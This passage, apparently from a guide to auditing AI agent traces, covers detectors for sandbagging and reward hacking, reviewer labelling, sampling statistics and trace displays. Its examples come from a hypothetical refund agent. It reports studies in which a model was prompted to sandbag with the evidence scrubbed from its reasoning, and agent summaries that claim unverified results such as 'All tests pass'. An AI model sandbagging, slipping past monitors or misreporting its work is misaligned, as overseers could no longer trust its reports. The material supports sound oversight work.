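The MALT results probably overstate how well these detectors would find deliberate deception. METR found no severe sandbagging in ordinary runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. Many of the resulting examples were obvious. The reward hacking figures are also imprecise because they rest on only 103 unprompted examples. But newer models may make better detectors, and METR did little to tune its prompts.

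A year later, Quan and colleagues tested six models, most of them inexpensive, on 5,021 responses from six datasets. Two of the models were right more than 93% of the time. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, consist of long runs with tool calls and most closely resemble the shop's traces. On these, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets, and the share of real cases they caught fell by about 25 to 28 points. The comparison doesn't show what caused the drop, because the datasets also differ in length, in the kinds of cheating they contain and in how people labelled them.

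At the same threshold, false-positive rates varied by model, from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. On the shop's 39,800 sound runs, those rates would produce about 876 and 14,049 false flags, respectively.

Training a detector on labelled examples did not reliably solve the problem either. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Its AUROC rose on five of the six but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other. Training can therefore improve a detector's results on several datasets combined and still make it worse on a particular company's data.

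### What a working citation proves

Requiring a detector to cite its evidence makes its findings much easier to check. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) studied simulated company workflows in which several agents share the work. In one, each service agent pays a customer an amount within its own limit, but the payments together exceed the company's cap. An auditing agent read the traces and reported what had gone wrong. It had to name the steps that supported each finding, and a program checked that those steps existed.

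The researchers tried this on 100 traces, 44 of which contained a planted failure. With the required format, 80 of the auditing agent's 81 findings had citations that led to a real step. When the same model reported in free text, only 42 of 87 did. Even with the format, detection varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found all 44 planted failures, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning found 18 with the same instructions.

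Ma and colleagues then gave the auditing agent 100 traces from an outside collection covering seven agent frameworks. It reported 29 findings, and all 95 pieces of evidence behind them led to a real step and an exact quotation. This shows that the agent didn't invent its evidence, but not how many of the 29 findings were correct or what the agent missed.

A finding can be wrong even if every quotation in it is accurate. In the evidence file for rule B, the agent's answer was a violation only because the customer ordered after the policy changed. If she had ordered earlier and kept the longer period, a detector that didn't cite the order date could have quoted the agent's "30 days" and the current policy's "14 days" accurately and still been wrong. A program can check whether a quotation exists, but someone has to judge whether it proves the claim and look for evidence against it. Ma and colleagues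 make that judgment in a separate step and treat a finding that fails it as a lead at most.

Their results also suggest that some apparent false positives are real problems, because a trace without a planted failure can contain an accidental one. The auditing agent reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without a planted failure, which would be a very high error rate if all of them were false alarms. After the team repaired the workflows and ran them another 100 times, the agent reported problems beyond the planted kind in 30 runs. A case-by-case assessment classed 14 of these as related risks, 14 as ordinary operational failures and 2 as unproven leads. A shop that has labelled its traces only for rule B should therefore read a few of the apparent false positives before dismissing them, since some may be violations of another rule.

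### A fixed rule that measures the wrong thing

Fixed rules can be poor detectors of behaviour, even though they don't invent evidence and they give the same answer every time. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested whether agents solving arithmetic problems checked the results of a calculator that was wrong 15% of the time. Their rule counted a run as verified if the agent sent the same calculation to the calculator again.

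The rule missed agents that corrected an error without calling the calculator again. If the calculator returned 29 for a quantity that was really 30, an agent might continue with 30, and the rule would record no check. When an agent was stuck in a loop and repeated its calculations, the rule wrongly counted each repetition as verification.

A human reviewer labelled 81 traces for the same behaviour and agreed with the rule on 67 of them, or 83%. This sounds respectable, but the reviewer had found genuine verification in only 6 of the 81. By calculation from the published counts, the comparison looked like this:

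| | Reviewer: verified | Reviewer: not verified |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Rule: not verified | 2 | 63 |

The rule's precision was 25%. Its overall agreement with the reviewer was high because most traces were negative, but its kappa was only 0.29. A detector that never reported verification would have been useless, yet it would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 traces (93%), more than the rule did. For a rare behaviour such as a breach of rule B, the shop should never accept a plain agreement rate as evidence that a detector works.

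Revising a rule can also change the results even if the agent stays the same. Another of the team's rules checked whether a wrong calculator result affected later steps. For one model, the original version left 56 of 155 cases undecided, while a revised version left 6 undecided on the same traces. If the shop changed its detector between September and October, it would have to run the new version on both months before comparing them.

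The reviewer in this study could see the automatic labels and, for about three quarters of the 90 traces in the full review, confirmed all of a trace's labels with a single action. Adeniji and colleagues therefore asked two other people to label 40 randomly chosen traces without seeing any earlier labels. Both again agreed poorly with the rule, with kappas of 0.28 and −0.18 (a negative value is worse than chance). They agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 traces, a kappa of 0.29. They understood what counts as verification differently, so no detector could have matched both of them.

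### Labels from people

A detector's measured accuracy can be no more reliable than the labels used to calculate it, so the shop has to take some care over how its two reviewers assign them.

The shop first needs suitable traces. A random sample of 400 runs would contain about two breaches of rule B, far too few to measure recall. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately choosing traces from every class of the rubric, from cases where the detector was unsure, and from runs it did not flag. If real violations are still scarce, the shop can write artificial ones, although these tend to be more obvious than real ones. To estimate how many violations the detector missed in the whole month, the shop needs a separate sample of unflagged runs.

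The reviewers should label traces without seeing the detector's verdict. Someone who has just read a confident explanation of why a message breaks the rule will find it harder to notice if the explanation is wrong. The people who checked AgentPex had this disadvantage too. Inspect Scout lets reviewers label either in the plain view of a trace or next to the detector's result. Meridian Labs describes labelling next to the result as natural, and it is convenient for improving a rubric, but labels made that way are weak evidence of accuracy. The reviewers should also see the traces in random order, so that a run of obvious violations doesn't change how they judge the next trace.

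UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests that one person may be enough to label each trace for objective questions, such as whether code is valid, while subjective questions may need several. One careful reader can label whether a payment came before its approval, but at least two people, working separately, need to label whether an omission made an answer misleading.

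Suppose reviewers R-01 and R-02 label the same 100 traces for rule B, from a set in which the auditors deliberately included many likely violations. R-01 finds 32 violations and R-02 finds 22, including 20 that both find. They agree on 86 traces, with a kappa of about 0.65. When they compare notes, they see that 11 of their 14 disagreements concern the same kind of message, in which the agent promised the money within three days when the policy was five working days. R-01 counted this as a misstatement of the refund policy, but R-02 thought the rule covered only who is entitled to a refund.

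The rubric didn't settle the question, so neither reviewer was careless. It is better to ask the owner of the policy, write the answer into the rubric with an example, and label again. If the senior reviewer just decided the 11 cases, the rubric would stay unclear and the detector would have no rule to apply when the question came up again. The three remaining disagreements may be borderline cases or slips of attention. If many disagreements remained after several revisions, the rule might be too vague for a detector, and the shop might have to send those runs to a person.

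Auditors should split the labelled traces at the start, using one part to improve the detector and keeping the other for a final test. Traces used to revise the rubric can't test it fairly. Inspect Scout lets auditors mark these splits in the validation file. If the final test leads to another revision, they need fresh traces for the next test.

Mistakes in the labels also distort the results. MALT includes 8,229 traces that METR presumes to be sound but that nobody fully checked. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so even a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of around 6% on these traces, three times the rate in the rule B example. METR therefore reports its results only on the traces that people reviewed. The shop's labels would have the same problem if it treated every run without a customer complaint as free of misstatements.

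Human labels are especially important when the detector and the agent use the same model or similar ones. Suppose the refund policy reads "14 days from delivery, or 30 for members", and the agent misreads it and tells a non-member that she has 30 days. A detector that runs on the same model may make the same mistake and pass the message. Dubois and colleagues warn that models used as graders sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

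Using another company's model for the detector may reduce the problem, but different models can share mistakes. A person should read any run on which two detectors disagree, though detectors that agree may both be wrong. The auditors can look for shared errors by testing the detector on violations that the reviewers found without one. If most of the violations it misses involve the clause about members, the detector is probably making the same mistake as the agent.

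## How many runs to read, and what the sample proves

The detector for rule B flags 976 of the month's 40,000 runs, and the two reviewers can read about 3,000 traces a month. If they read every flagged run, they can also read about 2,000 of the 39,024 unflagged ones. What they can conclude depends on how many of those they read and how they choose them.

### Four ways to choose runs

With random selection, every run has the same chance of being chosen, so the reviewers can estimate a rate for the whole month. If they chose all 3,000 runs this way, they could expect to find about 15 of the 200 violations of rule B. Finding 15 would give an estimate of 200 for the month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 110 to 330. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of samples.) But the reviewers would leave about 185 misled customers undiscovered.

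Stratified selection means dividing the runs into groups and drawing a random sample from each, which gives a rate for every group. The shop receives about 800 Spanish claims for damaged goods a month, and a random sample of 3,000 runs would include only about 60 of them. To get a usable rate for these claims, the reviewers can treat them as a separate group and read 300. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling groups that are rare but important, such as conversations about a mental health crisis.

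In risk-based selection, reviewers pick runs that seem likely to contain a problem, such as refunds just below $200. They find more problems per hour but can't estimate the overall rate of problems from these runs.

Reading only flagged runs is an extreme case of this. The reviewers would learn nothing about what the detector missed. They would find 180 violations whether it caught 90% of 200 or 30% of 600.

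Auditors can combine these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which AI researchers have to explain work that AI systems helped them produce. Auditors could choose projects for their importance or because of warning signs, but Bodkin and colleagues want them to choose some at random or by stratified sampling so that they can track trends.

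### Weights

In a mixed design, the shop's reviewers read all 976 flagged runs and 2,000 random unflagged ones. Each unflagged run they read then has to represent 39,024 / 2,000, or about 19.5 runs. This number is its weight. Suppose they find one violation among the 2,000:

| Group | Runs | Read | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 976 | 976 | 1 | 180 | 180 |
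| Unflagged | 39,024 | 2,000 | 19.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 40,000 | 2,976 | | 181 | 200 |

Without the weights, the reviewers would report a violation rate of 6.1% (181 of 2,976 runs) instead of 0.5%. The weighted estimate is still uncertain because it depends on a single violation found among the unflagged runs. The 95% interval for the month's total violations is 181 to about 290. That is about half as wide as the interval from reading 3,000 runs at random, and the reviewers have found 181 affected customers instead of 15.

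Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors for faulty benchmark tasks in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged traces. One detector, running on GPT-5.4, looked for unclear instructions about answer format. It flagged 14 of the 20 violations that people confirmed, an apparent recall of 70%. But the team had read a much smaller share of the unflagged traces, so each missed violation in the sample represented many others. After weighting to account for this, recall was 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%.

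A run's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection, so reviewers can't calculate a weight for a run they picked on a hunch. They can put such runs in a separate group with a weight of 1, provided they sample the remaining runs at random.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a program that recalculates the selection chances after every record an auditor checks:

chance of choosing a group = ε × (its share of unchecked records) + (1 − ε) × (its share of expected variation)

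The expected variation is the number of unchecked records in the group multiplied by the predicted standard deviation of their effect on the final score. The first term keeps some of the selection random in case the predictions are wrong, the second directs auditors to groups where the answer is still uncertain, and ε sets the balance between them. The auditors stop when the interval is narrow enough, so they need a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often they look at it. Reviewers who recalculated an ordinary interval after every trace and stopped when they liked the result would report misleadingly low rates too often.

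### The chance of seeing at least one violation

If a share p of runs contains a problem, one random run is sound with probability 1 − p, and n random runs are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

chance of seeing at least one problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For rule B, p is 0.005, so the chance of finding at least one violation is 39% with 100 runs, 78% with 300 and 95% with 598. Finding common problems takes far fewer runs. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would. At lower rates, they expect auditors to depend more on warning signs.

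Finding one violation is also much easier than measuring how common violations are. The 598 runs would contain three violations on average, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Often the reviewers find nothing and need to know what that proves. They can look for the highest rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The result is the rule of three:

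highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

Zero violations in 300 random runs therefore shows only that the violation rate is probably below 1%. In the shop, a 1% rate would mean 400 runs with violations a month, twice the actual number.

The rule assumes that reviewers notice every violation they read. If they notice only some, Mohl and colleagues in effect divide the result by the share that the reviewers notice. To rule out a rate of 5%, a reviewer who notices every violation needs about 60 clean traces, and one who notices 80% needs about 75. A detector that catches half needs about 120, assuming that people check whatever it flags. If the shop's reviewers notice 80% of violations, their 300 clean runs rule out only rates above 1.25%.

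### What 2,000 unflagged runs can show

The detector misses 20 violations of rule B, which are somewhere among the 39,024 unflagged runs. A sample of 2,000 would contain about one of them on average. The chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 2,000 / 39,024)^20 ≈ 35%

So in about one month in three, the reviewers would find no missed violations and might report that the detector catches everything. By the rule of three, finding none in 2,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.15%, or about 58 missed violations. The detector's recall could then be as low as 180 / (180 + 58), or about 76%.

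Reading more runs helps only slowly. To cut the 35% to 5%, the reviewers would have to read about 5,400 unflagged runs. They could instead combine the samples from three months. If they found no violations in those 6,000 runs, they could estimate that the detector misses at most about 20 a month, provided that neither the agent nor the detector had changed in that time.

They could also avoid reading runs that can't contain a violation. Suppose the agent mentions refund terms in only 12,000 of the unflagged runs, and a program can identify them. If the reviewers read 1,800 of these, the chance of missing all 20 violations falls to about 4%, and if they find none, this group probably contains at most about 20. But they need to be sure the program works. If they use the remaining 200 reads to check the other 27,024 runs and find nothing, that sample alone can't rule out about 400 violations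 there.

Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size for validating a detector as an open question. Mohl and colleagues suggest about 100 confirmed violations, enough to estimate even a poor detector's recall to within 10 percentage points. Finding that many would mean reading around 1,000 random traces at a base rate of 10%, or 20,000 at the shop's 0.5%. Mohl and colleagues had trouble reaching 100 even though they oversampled flagged traces, so their recall estimates have wide intervals.

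### Correcting a detector's count

The share of runs that a detector flags depends on its error rates as well as on the true rate:

flag rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which dates from 1978, to language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the judge's recall and false-positive rate from a sample that people have labelled. For rule B, the detector flags 976 of 40,000 runs, or 2.44%, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%:

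(2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 0.5%

This is exactly right, but only because the example uses the detector's true error rates. If the labelled sample had put the false-positive rate at 1.5%, the estimate would have been 1.1%. At 2.5%, it would have been negative. Lee and colleagues therefore give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ + T² × R(1 − R)/m₁] / (R + S − 1)

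F is the share of the n scanned runs that the detector flags, T is the estimated true rate of violations, and R is the detector's recall. S is the share of sound runs that it leaves unflagged. The labelled sample contains m₀ sound runs and m₁ violations. With 200 sound runs and 100 violations, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, more than four times the estimate. The month's total could be from almost no violations to nearly 1,100. Scanning more runs would barely narrow the margin, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 sound runs in the labelled sample.

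For a rare problem, then, the shop gets a much better estimate by reading all the flagged runs and a sample of the rest. The correction works better for common problems. Lee and colleagues compared it with estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels. By their formula, if a detector is right 90% of the time on both sound and faulty runs, the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the detector would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

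In a simulation with a fairly inaccurate judge, intervals calculated from its raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The correction remains valid when violations are more common in the labelled sample than in ordinary traffic, but only if the detector's error rates are the same on both.

That condition can fail when the agent changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured R + S − 1 (recall plus specificity minus one), the denominator in the margin formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, and a small value magnifies every error in the labelled sample. On biology questions, a judge running on Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the worse model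 appear better with high confidence. The shop should therefore label new runs when it changes the agent's model or prompt, even if the detector stays the same.

### Tolerable and expected error in financial audits

Financial auditors also have to judge thousands of transactions from a sample. Auditors of listed companies in the United States follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Before testing a control such as "a manager approves every payment", an auditor sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations at which she would still rely on the control as planned. She also considers how many deviations she expects and how much risk of a wrong conclusion she can accept.

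In the standard's example, the tolerable deviation rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, she may conclude that the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low, which agrees with the rule of three. If she finds two, she may conclude that the risk is too high, because the true rate could plausibly be about 10% even though the sample rate is 3.3%.

The expected rate matters because a sample that allows no violations will often fail even when the true rate is tolerable. Suppose the shop sets a tolerable rate of 1% for rule B, and the true rate is 0.5%. If it reads 300 runs and requires zero violations, it will find at least one 78% of the time. If it reads 1,200 runs, it can allow up to six violations and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, but it will find more than six about 40% of the time.

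The sample size needed barely depends on the number of runs in the month. Zero violations in 300 random runs supports the same 1% upper limit on the violation rate whether the shop has 40,000 runs or 4 million, so a policy of reading "1% of all runs" gives a small shop too little evidence and a large one more than it needs.

The shop shouldn't copy the 5% figure, though. The PCAOB points out that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper, so deviations from a control are usually more common than errors in the accounts. But a breach of rule B directly harms a customer, and at a 5% breach rate the agent would mislead 2,000 customers a month.

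Two other parts of the standard do suit reviews of agents. If an auditor can't examine a selected item, she should ordinarily count it as a deviation, as the shop does in the higher of its two rates for rule A. She also has to allow for errors that don't come from sampling, such as failing to recognise a misstatement in a document she has read. (An amendment to the paragraph on these errors takes effect on 15 December 2026.) A larger sample doesn't prevent such errors, because reviewers who misunderstand the refund policy would still misjudge runs even if they read all 40,000.

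### Runs that share a prompt

Bodkin et al. and Mohl et al. both assume in their calculations that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Agent runs often don't meet this condition. When several clerks process refunds, one clerk's misunderstanding affects only her own cases. But every run of an agent uses the same prompt and model, so one wrong sentence in the prompt can mislead every customer who asks the same question.

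Clustered violations do little harm to a random sample from a finished month, because the calculation relies on the reviewers choosing runs at random. Suppose all 200 violations happened on two days when the shop mistakenly loaded an old policy. A random sample of 598 runs from the whole month would still have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the reviewers saved time by taking all 598 from one randomly chosen day, they would miss every violation at least 93% of the time, since 28 of the 30 days had none. The PCAOB advises auditors to use a method that can select items from the entire period.

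Shared causes matter more when the shop wants to predict future errors. Two thousand clean runs under prompt 31 are good evidence about that prompt but little evidence about prompt 32. To learn how often a new prompt introduces a fault, the shop has to count prompt changes, and it may have made only five in a year.

A single violation can also matter more than its weight in the estimated rate. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the nature and cause of a deviation as well as the rate. If an agent quotes an old refund period because the old policy is still in its prompt, the reviewers should look for every conversation about refund periods that used that prompt before they rely on the estimated rate.

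### Failures too rare for a sample

Suppose that in one run in 100,000, the agent sends a refund to a stranger's card. At 40,000 runs a month, this would happen about once every two and a half months. If the reviewers read 3,000 random runs a month, they would have about a 3% chance of seeing a case each month. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need 300,000 clean runs, which would take more than eight years to read. Even if they read all 40,000 runs in a month and found nothing, they could only conclude, by the rule of three, that the future rate is below about one in 13,000.

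Mohl and colleagues also conclude that only an extremely large sample can rule out very low rates. They consider such rates acceptable in a benchmark, where a few faulty traces hardly change the score. For a company that pays out real money, whether a low rate is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure can do. Financial auditors examine some items individually for this reason, including any that could contain an error larger than the total error they will tolerate.

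To catch refunds sent to a stranger's card, the shop can have a program compare the card on every refund with the card that paid for the order. This covers all 40,000 runs, but if the check happens only at the end of the month, the money may be gone. It is safer to have the payment service reject any refund to a different card, so the agent can't make the mistake.

Fixed rules can't detect some severe failures, such as an agent threatening a customer who asks for a refund. The shop can have a language model check every run for threats, but the model will miss some. If it misses one, the reviewers' sample of 2,000 unflagged runs has only about a 5% chance of including it.

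## Showing one run to a reviewer

Once the shop has chosen which runs to read, its reviewers still have to notice the violations in them, which depends partly on what is on the screen. In the conversation of 18 September, for example, the only error was one number in one message, where the agent quoted the old refund period of 30 days instead of 14 because nobody had updated its prompt.

### Seven ways to display a run

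The software can present this run in several ways:

| Display | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Full step list | Every message, tool call and result in order, with "You have 30 days" somewhere in the middle |
| Summary | "Identified the customer and explained the refund terms" |
| Flowchart | Boxes for "find order", "explain refund period" and "end conversation", joined by arrows |
| Cited answer | "The customer has 30 days", with a link to that sentence in the agent's prompt |
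| Checklist of requirements | "Customer identified" and "refund period stated", each with a check mark |
| List of assumptions | "The refund period in the prompt is current" |
| Links from claims to evidence | "30 days" linked to prompt 31, with no link to policy 15 |

The step list contains the error, but the reviewer has to find it herself. The summary, flowchart and checklist omit the number. The citation could even mislead her, because it leads to the outdated prompt, which is consistent with what the agent did. The last two displays give her a good lead only if whoever builds them realises the prompt may be out of date.

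### What an agent's own summary leaves out

The easiest display to produce is the summary that the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. When a language model tried to work out from the summary alone which kinds of action the log contained, its average F1 score was 0.20 out of 1.

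These summaries gave little warning of trouble. The summaries omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed its code than in other sessions.

Some summaries also contained results that the agent had never checked. One included the claim "All tests pass", although the agent had only read files and searched their text. The study doesn't establish how common this is, because a language model matched claims to actions, and its matches agreed poorly with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.19).

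When a coding agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the log. If the same happens outside coding, a refund agent that planned to ask a supervisor and then paid without waiting might still describe the steps in the planned order. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review software mark any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. In the shop, the software would mark "the customer has received $240" until somebody checked the payment service.

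### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works through a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

#### Errors in plain view

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, which contains the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They gave the agent three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list a website's tuna appetizers, and compare annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 appetizer attempts, and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

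In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to spot. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct total. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, one because the software flagged this and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

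Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely. Reviewers who work this way would catch an incorrect refund period of 300 days but probably not one of 30. The study doesn't show what share of errors a reviewer would catch, because participants could also change the task or the agent's plan along the way.

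#### Flowchart, citations and specification

The second study tested three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes and arrows. The citation display gave a written answer with a brief justification and links to screenshots. The specification combined a checklist of requirements with a list of assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, returned to finished tasks and judged whether the output was correct. They could always open the full trace.

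Each display came with three tasks, and the agent had got two of them wrong. The counts below are arithmetic from the published percentages.

| Display | Correct judgments on wrong outputs | Correct judgments on right outputs | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

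The specification looks best, but the tasks were not balanced. People judged hikes in Yellowstone with the flowchart and gyms in New York with the specification, so the flowchart group may have had errors that were harder to spot. Participants could also answer "insufficient information", which the researchers accepted for both wrong outputs in the citation group but for only one of the two in each of the other groups.

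The sample is also small. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the 26-point gap between flowchart and specification would be about −2 to 54 points. Participants took a third longer with the specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, against four with the flowchart and two with citations), so some of the specification's advantage may have come from this extra reading.

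On average, participants preferred the specification, narrowly ahead of citations. When the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an output, the full trace came first, even though people using it in the first study had missed a lot.

#### The combined design

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It kept the full trace and linked each requirement and assumption to highlighted passages and screenshots. Each requirement was marked with a green check if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this design and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the outputs were wrong. In one of the wrong outputs, the agent had calculated that museum passes would save a group $195 instead of $265.

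Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new design, and the average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. These averages don't show how many errors people caught, but readers can calculate that from the published figures.

Each design received 48 judgments, 24 on right outputs and 24 on wrong ones, so an accuracy of 72.92% is 35 correct judgments and 77.08% is 37. With the ordinary trace, people who rejected a right output had a mean confidence of 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits two people who answered 1 and 2. Reviewers therefore accepted 22 of the 24 right outputs. With the new design, nobody rejected a right output, so reviewers accepted all 24.

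ordinary trace: 35 − 22 = 13 wrong outputs caught

new design: 37 − 24 = 13 wrong outputs caught

The published averages for confidence agree with these counts.

| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
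| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Reviewers missed 11 of 24 wrong outputs with either design, and accuracy improved only because they rejected two fewer correct outputs with the new one. The change in their confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, reviewers were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have sent the low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. With the new design, they were about equally sure in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped show which accepted outputs needed a second review.

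The researchers report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data, with a correction for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large.

| Effect of the new design | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

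Only the last interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The designs caught the same number of errors, but the true difference could still be about 28 percentage points in either direction, by a simple calculation that treats the judgments as independent. A study would need roughly 90 wrong outputs for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 55% to 75%.

The researchers also made the annotations by hand. Software that had to find the assumptions and highlight the right passages automatically would add mistakes. On the other hand, participants could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the designs. Several said they would not put in so much effort in everyday life.

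### Why a wrong run can look right

In the second study, half of the participants justified accepting a wrong output by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible series of steps can include one that is done badly. On 18 September the refund agent identified the customer, found her order and explained the refund period, as a careful human clerk would. The flowchart would look the same whether the agent wrote "14 days" or "30 days".

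Visible evidence can have a similar effect. Some participants accepted a wrong output because the display included supporting material for every criterion they could think of. In the third study, people often checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as sums, and missed errors elsewhere.

Green check marks add to the problem if they are based on the agent's own account. When Magentic-UI's trace wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the researchers marked that requirement as met, as automatic software might. If the refund agent wrongly writes that a return is "within the refund period" and the display turns this into a check mark, the mistake appears twice, and the second time it looks like independent confirmation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks raised people's confidence, but the new design changed several things at once, so the study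 can't isolate their effect.

Hiding the process altogether would be a mistake. Some participants found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped a step, such as when it recommended hikes for families without checking whether the hikes' reviewers had children. Others felt lost when the display separated facts from the steps that had produced them. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find, which an ordinary list of actions rarely makes clear.

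### Finding facts is not the same as finding errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that are useful for comparing these results. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they find and deal with the error. In the experiment, participants wore eye-tracking glasses and completed six programming tasks, which contained no defect, a blatant one or a silent one. The researchers planted the defects, so they could compare what participants believed about their checking with what they caught. By these definitions, the third Microsoft study found higher perceived oversight and no measurable change in effective oversight.

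A display can do well on a different measure, such as how quickly and accurately people find facts. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people searched the traces of long-running agents for facts such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with an older one, and they answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. One participant's score of 50% with the older interface accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

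The participants knew what to look for, and they learned from the quiz where to find it. A reviewer checking rule B would also benefit from finding an order date quickly, but only after she realised that the date might matter. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise a wrong output.

### LEDGER: from a claim back to its evidence

Reviewers often want to start with a claim and work backwards. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that arranges a trace in three layers for this purpose. The lowest layer contains the recorded messages, tool calls and results. The next layer groups related records, such as a command and its output, into evidence nodes, and gives files, tables and plots their own nodes. The top layer groups the nodes into phases of work, such as inspecting, executing and validating.

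Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, "produces" links an action to the file it created, "checked_by" links a change to the test that examined it, and "supports" links evidence to a claim. In the refund run, a reviewer could start from "30 days", follow the "supports" link back to prompt 31, and notice that no "checked_by" link leads to the current policy.

The team tried LEDGER on two sessions of the coding agent Codex. In one, the agent added a function to a software library and its tests passed. It then looked into how the library handles missing data points, repaired its function and ran another test. Its final message reported only a single passing run, while the graph linked each test to the behaviour it covered. In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph traced its conclusions back through a plot and tables to the source file. The graph also included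 a failed script and the repair that followed.

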